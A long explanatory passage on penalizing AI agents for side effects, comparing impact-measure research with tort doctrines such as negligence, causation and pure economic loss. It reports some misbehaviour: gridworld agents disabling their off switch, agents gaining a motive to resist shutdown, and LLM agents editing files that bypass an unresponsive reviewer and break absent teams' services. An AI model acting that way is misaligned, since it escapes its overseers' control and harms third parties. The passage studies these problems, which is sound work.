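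In this simple form, the bonus gives the agent a reason to take the sushi, since some future task might involve sushi. To remove that incentive, the method adds an imaginary second agent that has followed the baseline, for instance by doing nothing, and gives the bonus only when both agents have reached the goal. If the real agent is three steps from a goal and the imaginary one is five steps away, the bonus is γ^5, so the real agent gains nothing by being closer. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the imaginary agent can never reach a state with sushi in it, so the real one has no reason to save the dish. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a world without chance events, this removes every incentive to interfere and produces the same incentives as relative reachability. Chance events are harder to handle. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should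 not prevent those accidents, but it should also not break the vase the other nine times, and it is unclear how to set this up outside a simulation.

### What the early tests found

In the 2018 gridworlds, relative reachability and attainable utility solved the box problem with every baseline, while the older measure always failed. Across the sushi, vase and box tests combined, the first two measures did best with the stepwise baseline. Relative reachability without a discount also did well with the inaction baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so that version did not penalize it, and the agent had nothing to undo.

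For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average score on a hidden measure of what the designer truly wanted. A real designer lacks such a measure, and anyone who had one could put it in the reward and would not need an impact penalty. The results show that a good weight exists for these small rooms, but not that somebody could find it without that measure.

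Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid: jamming a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. An ordinary agent failed the first three. An agent with the attainable utility penalty, using the stepwise baseline and simulated futures, passed all five. With plain inaction as the baseline instead, the agent put the vase back, and with the starting state as the baseline, it blocked the pallet. The penalty worked with random auxiliary goals, and as few as five were enough in the crate test.

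With a weight λ above 1, however, the agent never reached the goal. Reaching it ends the episode, after which the agent can collect none of its auxiliary rewards, so the scaled penalty is exactly 1. The task reward is also 1, so the agent's net reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

The future-tasks agent caused no side effects in the vase room, the box room, or a puzzle with two boxes and two coins. An agent without the bonus caused an average of 1, 1 and 2 side effects, respectively. With three boxes, calculating the bonus exactly required too much memory. A neural network could still estimate it, but the agent using that estimate caused about 1 side effect per episode, compared with 3 for the agent without the bonus.

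A room with a few dozen states is much simpler than an office server. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a much larger test and warned that impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive, so a small disturbance can spread across the grid. The agent earns reward for building or removing patterns of one color. The reward ignores green patterns, and the test counts any disturbance to them as a side effect.

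In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. They had the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress what it saw into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. This reward had no particular connection with green cells.

| SafeLife task | Side effects, as a share of an unpenalized agent's | Task reward, compared with that agent's |
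|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These are good results for such an uninformative penalty, and nobody fully understands them. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, the opposite of what the earlier gridworlds had suggested. A cruder penalty, charged for every cell that differed from its starting value, left fewer side effects than attainable utility in two of the four tasks, though its agent earned less reward. It failed in the task where new cells appeared at random, and its agent usually earned no reward there. In the other three tasks, the green cells stay put unless the agent disturbs them, so the starting state is a suitable baseline.

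The agents were also tested on the levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase as the number of levels grew. The agent's behavior remained sensitive to the penalty's weight. In the simplest building task, raising the weight's final value from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving entirely.

### Difficulties with all three parts

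Lindner and colleagues find unsolved problems with the baseline, the deviation and the weight. Doing nothing is a safe baseline for a cleaning robot but not for a car on a highway. If doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, an agent driving the car is not penalized for harms that the crash would have caused anyway. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, it can spill coffee all over the car without penalty. An expert could write a safe default for driving, but that takes time and has to be done again for each kind of task.

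Lindner and colleagues also criticize the existing answers to offsetting. For cases like the open door, Krakovna and colleagues had proposed returning to the inaction baseline and designing the task reward so that it rewards lasting results. An agent that earned points at every step while the vase was whole would have no reason to put it back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore harm caused by the finished task. Many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps collecting points after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of completing the task, which the agent should leave alone, from the effects of getting there, which it should clean up. They can explain how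 to do this only for tasks with a definite goal.

Chaotic environments cause another problem. If every movement eventually changes the weather, every action produces an enormous deviation, so the agent either does nothing or needs a penalty weight too low to restrain it. Better prediction makes this worse, because a more capable agent foresees more of its trivial effects. A coarser description of the world would help by leaving out details such as individual gusts of wind. The SafeLife results offer some support for this idea. Patterns there are also chaotic, and the penalty that reduced side effects while leaving the agent able to work used a one-number summary of the screen.

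Deviation also doesn't measure whether a change is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It will choose the process with the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and the alternative gives off only oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because the agent will shut the plant if the weight is high and produce the toxic waste if it is low. The penalty would also discourage the agent from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a free way to do so. An attainable utility penalty can in principle distinguish good changes from bad ones if the designer chooses auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, but the penalty was supposed to avoid the problem of writing those values down. Other researchers have proposed penalties based on other people's welfare.

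The simulated futures are also flawed, because in them the agent takes one action and then does nothing. An agent considering a jump, for example, has to evaluate it without the landing. Lindner and colleagues would rather simulate what the agent plans to do next.

Finally, the designer has to choose the penalty's weight. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret it as how much the designer doubts the stated reward, and suggest starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range can be too narrow to find this way. Suppose a robot abandons its task at any weight above 0.65 and breaks a vase at any weight below 0.6. A designer who starts at 0.9 and goes down by 0.2 at a time will see the robot do nothing at 0.7 and break the vase at 0.5. The weight also has to convert deviation into units of reward, and doubt about the reward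 is a poor guide to choosing it. Lindner and colleagues mention another interpretation, in which the designer sets a limit on impact and the weight is whatever value keeps the agent within that limit.

They also suggest using the penalty as an alarm. A high value could prompt the agent to ask a person before going ahead, instead of only reducing the action's reward. This may suit an office agent better, since the user is often there to answer.

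### Charging language-model agents

An agent built on a language model usually arrives already trained, so a developer or deployer who wants to charge it for side effects may have to do so while it works. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility for this purpose without choosing a fixed weight for the penalty. The main model scores each available action for usefulness. Several smaller models, the overseers, score the same actions for concerns such as honesty or harm. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a cautious fallback action. The system then picks the action with the highest usefulness score after subtracting the weighted penalty.

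The weight changes after every step:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η · (ℓ_t − α)

Here ℓ_t is the loss just observed, α is the rate of loss the operator will tolerate, and η sets how fast the weight changes. With η at 0.1 and α at 0.10, a violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so the changes cancel out when one step in ten contains a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss approaches α or falls below it over time, whatever situations the agent meets, provided the fallback is harmless and the overseers can distinguish it from every other action.

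They tried this on a text adventure game in which people had labeled ethical violations such as stealing and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. Without a penalty, the violation rate was 21.5% and the average reward was 54.0. With a target of 10%, the violation rate was 10.9% and the average reward was 49.0, a difference in reward smaller than the variation between runs. With a looser target of 15%, the violation rate was 12.7% and the player lost no reward. Always choosing the least harmful action eliminated violations but reduced the reward to 35.0.

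This method puts the limit-based reading of the weight into practice. People choose an acceptable rate of harm instead of the weight itself, and a rate of harm is at least easier for an ordinary person to discuss. But the system has to find out after each step whether harm occurred, and a third party's loss may come to light weeks later or never. The proof tolerates some delay but does not cover losses that nobody reports. Overman and Bayati also say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. The violations were also listed in advance, since people had already sorted them into 13 categories.

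The penalty has to be combined with a task reward, whether or not it has a fixed weight. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on penalties for what an agent does on the way to its goal, reports experiments in which training on the penalty alone reduced task success to zero in every run.

In October 2026, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein tested a more direct charge in *The Helpful Agent Problem*. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, here called Alice and Bob, work on separate tasks in the same codebase. Alice needs a change to a file that Bob owns. Such requests are supposed to go to a reviewer, who has stopped answering. Bob can edit the file for her, which the paper calls a favor. In the tasks it calls traps, the obvious edit breaks a service that belongs to an absent team, although a safe edit would serve Alice just as well. The absent team is in the same position as the other firm on the server.

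Each agent normally earned 10 points for every hidden test its own work passed. Under the penalty, everyone in the conversation also lost 10 points for every failed test of an absent team's service. The share of favors that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. Agents did favors in 70.5% of tasks, down from 77.5%. Each condition had 200 tasks, so harmful favors fell from 68 to 34 while harmless ones rose from 87 to 107. Most of the improvement therefore came from agents doing favors more carefully.

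The transcripts include both kinds of change. In one task without the penalty, Bob raised a size limit from 100 to 1,000 for every service that used it. With the penalty, Alice proposed a separate limit for her own service, and Bob added it. In another task, the penalty discouraged a harmless favor. Bob had originally extended the storage period for one team's logs, but under the penalty he said he had no objection to the change and still did not make it. Alice kept appealing to the silent reviewer.

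The agents lost points only for broken services and could change anything else without penalty, so this was not an impact penalty in the sense of the earlier work. The penalty was also a rule in their written instructions, and no training took place. It counted failed tests, each tied to somebody's loss, but giving one failed test the same weight as one passed test was arbitrary. An outage of an absent team's payment system would have harmed that team far more than a 10-point deduction reflected.

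The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from the charge itself, because agents in that condition also received a running report of the failures they were charged for. In a separate condition, Choudhury and colleagues removed the charge and told the agents after each task which edit had broken which service. The favor rate rose to 87.0%, and only 20.7% of favors did harm. That is 36 harmful favors in 200 tasks, almost the same number as under the charge, with 33 more favors overall. For these agents, being told exactly what they had broken protected the absent teams about as well as a fine, without making Bob less willing to help.

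## Should an agent be charged for change, or only for harm to someone?

An impact penalty applies to any change an agent makes, whether or not anybody minds. A tort claim requires someone to have suffered a loss to an interest that tort law protects, such as their body, property or use of land. Many changes would therefore incur the penalty but support no tort claim, either because they hurt nobody or because the losses they cause fall outside the protected interests.

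Suppose the other firm on the shared server is a competitor, and the company's agent bids for contracts as well as clearing old files. The competitor bids $100,000 for a job that would cost it $90,000. The agent bids $97,000 for the same job, which would cost the company $88,000, and wins, so the competitor loses the $10,000 profit it would have made. Later the agent deletes some of the competitor's files, which costs the competitor another $10,000. An impact penalty could easily be larger for the bid, because a new contract changes what dozens of people do for months, while the deletion changes a few records on a disk. In tort, the company owes nothing for the bid but may well owe $10,000 for the files.

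### Losses that courts leave where they fall

The rule about competition goes back at least to 1410, when two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a newcomer whose school had forced them to cut their fees from as much as 40 pence a quarter to 12. The English court gave them no remedy, although they had lost money. The essay *Why pure economic loss is generally not recoverable in negligence* points out that the opposite rule would cover ordinary shopping, since anyone who chooses one shop over another costs the second shop money. People could hardly do anything if they had to pay for every such loss.

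Economists have another reason, which is that others gain more than the competitor loses. The competitor loses $10,000, but the company makes $9,000 and the customer saves $3,000. Together the three are $2,000 better off, because the company can do the work for $2,000 less. If the company had to pay the competitor $10,000 for winning, it would not bid, and the more expensive firm would get the job. The deletion is different because nobody gains what the competitor loses. Bussani, Palmer and Parisi, in *The Comparative Law and Economics of Pure Economic Loss*, argue that a financial loss should be recoverable in tort only to the extent that it is also a loss to society. They find that European courts mostly reach results consistent with this, although the courts give quite different reasons.

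Courts also reject many claims for pure economic loss that have nothing to do with competition. *The Economic Loss Rule* (Farnsworth, 2016) defines pure economic loss as a loss of money without any personal injury or property damage. In one of its examples, a truck driver carelessly destroys a low bridge, and a restaurant on the far side loses business but generally cannot recover its losses from the driver. Bernstein's *Keep It Simple* stresses that this looks odd by the ordinary standards of negligence, because the defendant was careless and the harm was typically foreseeable. Strict liability does not remove the limit either. Geistfeld notes that manufacturers who are strictly liable for physical harm from a defective product generally owe nothing in tort for lost profits when the product damages only itself.

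Farnsworth gives two reasons for the limits: people who can protect themselves by contract should do so, and one careless act should not create open-ended liability. He thinks a third reason, that money matters less than physical harm, is mostly nonsense. He also warns against a blanket ban on claims for purely financial losses, since clients can and do sue their lawyers for such losses. Courts have disagreed about whether erased data, such as the deleted files, counts as damaged property. Even if the loss is purely financial, neither of Farnsworth's reasons for refusing the claim applies, because the competitor has no contract with the company and the loss is a definite sum that falls on one firm.

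A designer who doesn't make these distinctions may penalize competition. *AgentDoG* (2026), which classifies the harms AI agents do, includes any behavior that causes "direct or indirect monetary loss". That covers both the winning bid and the deletion.

Trivial annoyance is another exclusion. A former Intel employee sent six mass emails to as many as 35,000 of the company's staff. In 2003, the California Supreme Court found that this was not trespass to Intel's computers, because the emails had neither damaged them nor interfered with how they worked. A similar claim over one unwanted notification from an agent would be even weaker, though the notification would have changed every recipient's inbox.

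Courts also refuse to hold people liable for consequences too remote to foresee. In the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), oil leaked from a ship in Sydney Harbour, drifted to a wharf where men were welding, and caught fire. The ship's operator did not have to pay for the wharf, because a reasonable person would not have expected that oil to burn on water. A similar limit would help with the problems that chaotic environments cause for impact penalties. But the designer would have to decide whose foresight counts. Using the agent's own foresight would penalize a more capable agent for more distant effects, while using an ordinary person's would let the agent ignore a disaster that it alone could predict.

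### What would have happened anyway

Even when the law protects against a type of loss, the defendant must have caused it. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. The inaction baseline makes the same kind of comparison, but a penalty using that baseline adds up every difference from the world in which the agent did nothing, whereas a court considers one particular loss after it has occurred.

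In a negligence case, the court also asks what would have happened without only the careless part of the conduct. If the company's fault was skipping the ownership check, the court compares the agent with one that ran the check and then cleared the files, not with one that did nothing. The check would have reduced the chance of a wrong deletion from 2% to 0.5%. So if a wrong deletion happens without it, there is a 75% chance (1.5/2) that the check would have prevented it. A court that decides on the balance of probabilities would find that the carelessness caused the loss.

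The but-for test gives a strange answer when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) describes a small simulation of such a case. A camper earns 10 points for choosing a safe campsite, or 20 for an easier one where the campfire will burn down the forest, and loses 100 if the forest burns. A pyromaniac will burn the forest whatever the camper does. The safe site therefore scores −90 and the unsafe one −80, so an ordinary agent learns to camp unsafely. Under the but-for test, the agent is not responsible for the fire, because the forest was going to burn anyway. A penalty with the inaction baseline would not count the fire against the agent either, for the same reason.

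A court dealt with a real fire like this in *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927). A fire started by a locomotive joined another of unknown origin, and together they destroyed the plaintiff's property. The Wisconsin court held the railway liable for the whole loss, although either fire alone would have destroyed the property. Otherwise, two careless people could each avoid liability by blaming the other. Herlau's repair similarly penalizes the agent for the fire only if its own action was a cause, and the test for a cause can consider what would have happened without the pyromaniac. With full blame, the unsafe site still brings −80, but the safe one now brings 10. The agent learned to camp safely, though Herlau had to supply the diagram of what could cause what.

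Suppose a faulty backup program would have wiped the competitor's files an hour after the agent deleted them. Measured against the inaction baseline, the deletion makes a difference for only that hour, because the files would then have been lost anyway. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) handles such cases, in which one cause preempts another, by holding fixed what actually happened. The backup program did not delete the files, since they were already gone. With that fact held fixed, the files would have survived if the agent had left them alone, so the agent caused the loss.

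The baseline's answer could still make sense as a measure of the amount owed. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy falling from a bridge grabbed a live wire and was electrocuted. The New Hampshire court said the fall might have killed or crippled him anyway, in which case the power company owed little for his lost future. Files with only an hour left might likewise be worth very little.

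### Penalties based on people's losses

Several research groups have tried to replace the amount of change with the effect on people. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward an agent partly for the prospects it leaves to others. When its task ends in state s', the agent receives

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ_V P(V) · V(s')

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward and γ is a discount factor. Each V is one possible estimate of how much reward others can expect from s' onward, and P(V) is its probability. The "caring coefficients" are α₁, which weights the agent's own reward, and α₂, which weights the reward others can expect.

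In one of their gridworlds, the shortest way to the exit crosses a garden, and the owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. If the agent gives the owner's losses no weight, it crosses the garden. With a weight of 1, it treats those losses as its own and goes around. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which also forces another walker to take the long way. A weight much higher than 1 can therefore make the agent spend more points to prevent a loss than the owner would have lost.

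The method gives mixed results for the bid. If the agent gives the competitor's loss a weight of 1 and ignores the customer, it compares a $9,000 profit with a $10,000 loss and does not bid. If it also counts the customer's $3,000 saving, it bids. So the designer has to account for everyone affected, including those who gain.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, count only losses. They compare how well off a person is with how well off that person would have been if the agent had taken some default action:

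h = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))]

The agent then maximizes U − λh, which resembles the formula for an impact penalty, with a person's loss in place of the deviation. The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both treatments, 80% survive, but the first harms nobody compared with no treatment, while the second kills some who would have lived without it, amounting to 10% of all patients. Doctors prefer the first treatment, but an agent that considers only survival rates would be indifferent between the two.

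The bid does the competitor $10,000 of harm if the default is not to bid, and none if the default is to compete as firms normally do. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever applies the definition.

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and some alternative would have left them better off, with causation tested in the way just described. A golfer who decides not to give a friend a set of clubs has not harmed him, because the friend had no reason to expect them. But the golfer has harmed him if the friend is his caddy and has received a new set every season. The same reasoning separates the agent's two actions, because the competitor could expect to keep its files but not to win the contract.

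Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for the default either, and regard the flexibility as an advantage. Tort law could supply much of that recipe, though none of these papers draws that inference. The interests it protects are roughly the things people may expect strangers to leave alone. Using them would again require a list, but listing a few interests is much easier than listing all the ways to damage them.

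The two groups disagree about using inaction as the default. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) objects that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues would change the default with the person's duties, so that a doctor who ignores guidelines and withholds treatment does harm, but a passing stranger who does nothing does not. They object that the rival definition counts too much as harm. Suppose an officer leaves a drowning soldier in a river and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. The officer could not have saved the soldier, but under the rival definition he harmed the soldier, because the definition allows a comparison with a case in which the second sniper holds fire.

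The designer also has to choose whose well-being counts. *Owner-Harm* (2026) defines the harm it studies as a drop in the utility of whoever deployed the agent. By that measure, deleting the competitor's files does not count as harm unless the competitor finds out and sues the deployer.

### What the agent would have to know

All these methods need information that an impact penalty can work without. The method of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues needs a probability distribution over what other people want and can achieve, and they say they have not addressed how to get a realistic one. They also have no general way to compare one person's gains with another's. The method of Richens and colleagues needs the person's utility function and a causal model of what would have happened otherwise. The method of Beckers and colleagues needs both, plus a default for each person.

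This information exists in some narrow fields. Using a model fitted to randomized trials, Richens and colleagues applied their penalty to doses of the drug aripiprazole and found that a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while giving up 2% of the benefit. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses a simple definition of harm, in which the system misleads an expert who would have been right without it, and limits how often this happens.

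Nobody runs trials on side effects that the instructions don't mention. If the designer had known that the competitor was on the server and what its files were worth, the instructions could have mentioned them. A language model can guess that firms dislike losing files, but not that one folder holds the only copy of a tender due on Friday. A developer also can't confirm an agent's estimates of harm just by watching it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that behavior alone does not reveal how much harm an AI system expects its decisions to do, because different internal models of the world can produce the same behavior.

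A rule based on protected interests requires the agent to know less in advance. The agent needs to find out whose files they are, which the $40 check would usually reveal, and can leave a stranger's files alone without knowing what they are worth. A court values the loss afterward, when the owner can produce evidence. A penalty in training still requires an estimate of the loss, but a rough market value is easier to find than a stranger's utility function.

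Some developers rely on the model's judgment instead. The guidance for Anthropic's model Claude, as quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), compares Claude to a contractor who follows clients' wishes but won't break safety codes that protect others. Claude should consider how likely harm is, what difference its own action makes and whether it is the proximate cause, and should generally hold unrequested behavior to a higher standard. A court would ask similar questions, but the guidance does not set a penalty based on the answers.

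### Can a benefit to one person offset harm to another?

Suppose deleting the competitor's files frees server space worth $12,000 to a third firm. If the agent's reward adds up everyone's welfare, the deletion raises the reward, because the third firm gains $2,000 more than the competitor loses. In tort, the company would still owe the competitor $10,000 for its loss.

Courts may reduce damages when a wrongful act also improved the thing it harmed, as when a flood leaves a field more fertile. They seldom subtract benefits to other people. The third firm's gain does not repair the competitor's loss, and if courts subtracted it, the company could decide, without asking, who should pay for other people's benefits. Courts would also have to trace and value gains to people outside the case.

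*Quantifying Harm* includes an extreme version, in which a hospital could save five patients by kidnapping a healthy passerby and taking his organs. Adding up utilities favors the kidnapping. If the default for each person is their current state of health, taking the organs harms the passerby and leaving him alone harms nobody. For less extreme cases, Beckers and colleagues suggest adding up the harms and applying an extra penalty when the average harm to some identifiable group, which can be a single person, is much higher than the average for everyone.

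Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues cap one version of their reward so that an agent gets no credit for leaving anyone better off than at the start. In one test, an agent could move a doll closer to most of the others who wanted to play with it. The agent moved the doll under the ordinary reward but left it in place under the capped one, because moving it would have made one of them worse off. The researchers admit that an agent can still do harm under the cap and then do just enough good to make up for it.

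Gifts from outsiders raise a related problem. Richens and colleagues give an example in which a thief takes money from a man, and the man's colleague then gives him the same amount. They count the theft as harm even though the man ends up no poorer. Similarly, American courts have traditionally not let a wrongdoer pay less because a friend or an insurer has already helped the victim.

The company would also have trouble collecting from the third firm, because courts seldom make people pay for benefits they did not request. An English judge observed in 1856 that a man whose shoes someone has cleaned without asking can do little but put them on. He may not have wanted to pay for clean shoes, and the cleaner could have asked first. The main exception is for emergencies when asking is impossible, so a doctor who treats an unconscious stranger can often claim a fee. The files on the server pose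 no such emergency. If the space is worth $12,000 to the third firm, it can offer the competitor $11,000 to clear the files itself.

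## Is it enough to charge an agent for careless harm?

Even with the $40 ownership check, the file-clearing agent has a 0.5% chance of deleting the other firm's files on each run, so some accidents will happen even when everyone takes reasonable care. The company would pay for those accidents under strict liability but not under negligence, so under a negligence rule someone has to decide how much care is enough.

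### The unattended barge

The best-known test for carelessness comes from a shipping case, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, the barge Anna C was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Two men working with a tug readjusted its lines, which then gave way, and the barge drifted against a tanker whose propeller broke a hole in it. Tugs with pumps were close enough to keep the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and it sank. The judge, Learned Hand, had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended.

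Hand made the answer depend on the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He noted that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbor, but also that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He ruled only that, in a busy wartime harbor, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking, and two companies connected with the tug owed a third each. Hand was judging the victim's care, but the same test works for people who injure others.

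### Why both rules lead to the same check

Suppose the company can also buy a more thorough ownership check, which costs $90 per run and cuts the chance of a wrong deletion to 0.2%. Without any check, the expected harm is $200 per run. The $40 check prevents $150 of that, so it easily passes Hand's test. The $90 check prevents $180, so it would also pass if compared with no check, but it costs $50 more than the $40 check and prevents only $30 more harm. Due care here is the $40 check, because each increase in care must prevent more additional harm than it costs.

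| Check | Expected harm per run | Check plus harm | Company's cost under strict liability | Company's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| $40 | $50 | $90 | $90 | $40 |
| $90 | $20 | $110 | $110 | $90 |

The $40 check is the company's cheapest option under either rule. Shavell gives the general argument. Let x be the amount an injurer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident and h the harm it causes. The best level of care, x*, minimizes x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the care and the harm, so the injurer's costs are also lowest at x*.

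Suppose a court applies a negligence rule and sets the standard of care at x*. Spending x* is enough to avoid liability, so an injurer gains nothing by spending more. An injurer who spends less has to pay for both the care and the harm, which comes to at least x* + p(x*)h, more than x*. So the injurer again chooses x*.

The company bears the remaining $50 of expected harm under strict liability, while the other firm bears it under negligence. In Shavell's model, no one is found liable under a negligence rule with the right standard, because everyone meets the standard. The other firm would therefore receive nothing for its lost files.

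### What the court has to know

Strict liability is easier for a court to apply because, once it knows who caused the harm, it only has to measure that harm. Under negligence, the court also has to determine the best level of care and how much care the injurer took. For the shared server, the court would need to know what each check costs and how much it reduces the risk.

If a court gets the standard wrong, it can change what the company does. Suppose the court wrongly required the $90 check. The company would expect to pay $90 whether it bought that check or bought the cheaper one and paid $50 in damages. It might well choose the expensive check to stay out of court, which would leave the two firms $20 worse off in total.

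Some kinds of care are also hard for a court to observe, such as how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror, which is Shavell's example. If a court can't observe this, it can't include it in the standard of care, so negligence gives drivers too little reason to do it. Strict liability gives them a reason because they pay for the accident regardless of what the court knows about how often they looked.

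An agent may be easier to observe than a driver, since it can record every command it runs. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, wants developers or deployers to keep tamper-evident logs of an agent's instructions, actions and approvals. Because the party that keeps the logs may also have to pay, Yao would let courts count missing or selective records against it.

But much of the care that goes into an agent comes before its first command. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that developers have to decide which errors matter most and when further training is no longer worth its cost. No single measure of accuracy suits every use. In a tool that reads medical scans, for instance, missing a tumor is usually worse than a false alarm, but too many false alarms make the tool useless. It is hard to tell from the log of one bad deletion whether the developer handled such choices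 sensibly.

### Precautions against surprises

The owner of the Anna C knew that barges sometimes break loose. With an unlisted side effect, perhaps nobody has estimated the probability of harm (P) or its severity (L), or set a standard of care. Legislatures sometimes write the standard, as in traffic laws, but ordinarily a jury decides what was reasonable, as Lawfare explains. The jury decides after the accident, when the hazard looks much more obvious than it did before.

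Negligence law can cover some side effects that nobody specified, because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the exact accident. Herbosch argues that it is enough for the category of harm to be foreseeable. A company that lets an agent delete files can foresee that the agent may delete the wrong ones, so on this view the deletion can be careless even if nobody thought of the particular firm or folder.

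Herbosch's argument relies partly on AI systems being limited to specific tasks, which makes their possible harms easy to identify. But agents can now write code, send mail and pay bills in one session. He accepts that more autonomous systems might cause kinds of harm nobody could predict. Even so, a versatile agent's permissions show some of the harms to expect. An agent that can send mail might tell the wrong people something, and one that can spend money might waste it.

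Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability for advanced AI, thinks negligence fails when harm comes from behavior that current science can't predict or prevent, because a court could not name any reasonable precaution that the developer left out. Ramakrishnan (2026) replies in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be careless, even if the developer had no way to make the model safer. He acknowledges that courts sometimes dismiss such claims before a jury hears them. A jury that did hear one would have to weigh all the model's benefits against all its risks, which is much harder than estimating the burden of an ownership check.

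Hand's formula can still account for some unforeseen harms if the precaution is general enough. Suppose an agent moves old files to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, at a cost of $5 per run, and there are a hundred ways it could delete something valuable by mistake, each with a 0.01% chance of causing a $10,000 loss. Each mistake has an expected loss of only $1, so none alone would justify the holding folder. Together they come to $100, so the folder is worth $5 if it prevents most of them. The company can work this out without listing the hundred mistakes, as long as it knows roughly how often agents delete things they shouldn't and what that usually costs. This extension of Hand's formula is an inference, but it suggests that a negligence rule for unlisted effects should concentrate on backups, test copies and other precautions that work against many hazards.

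The right precautions also depend on the setting, as they did in the harbor. A holding folder may be unnecessary on a laptop with one user and a good backup. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, cites this variety as a reason to keep negligence and product liability as the default rules for AI. An AI-enabled treadmill is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot, and he thinks flexible rules can account for this difference better than strict liability for everything.

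### Reasonable compared with whom?

Negligence law usually compares the defendant with a reasonable person in the same position. When an agent does the work, the comparison could be with a human doing the same job, with other agents, or with a reasonable developer or deployer.

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should require reasonable care from whoever designs, trains or uses them. In their view, replacing a human agent with a machine shouldn't reduce the care owed. So if an employee clearing the server by hand would have had to check who owned the files, the company can't avoid that duty by giving the job to software.

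The agent doesn't have to work the way a human would, though. When a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, Ayres and Balkin would treat the model as a product and ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to reduce the risk, such as testing it and filtering its output. They would not ask whether the model researched the story as a journalist should.

Herbosch likewise judges a deployer by the standards of the job. A doctor who uses an AI tool must act as a reasonably competent doctor would, which includes choosing a suitable tool and supervising it. Herbosch would relax the standard slightly for people who oversee long, repetitive tasks, since humans are bad at staying alert for rare mistakes.

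Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, would apply the reasonable-person standard to the AI system's own behavior. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, replaces the imaginary reasonable person with a statistic, so that an AI system is negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for all the humans and AI systems doing the same thing. Suppose humans clear 8,000 servers a year and make a harmful mistake on 1% of them, while agents clear 2,000 and make one on 0.5%. The combined rate is 0.9%, so an agent with a rate of 0.8% passes. If agents instead clear 8,000 and humans 2,000, the combined rate falls to 0.6% and the same agent fails. The standard gets stricter as agents improve and spread, and nobody has to examine how any of them works. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls it a middle ground between strict liability and negligence.

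This test can give a different answer from Hand's. If the combined rate for clearing servers were 2.5%, an agent with a 2% rate would pass without checking ownership, even though a $40 check would prevent $150 of expected harm. Doing better than average also doesn't show that an agent was careful if the average agent is careless.

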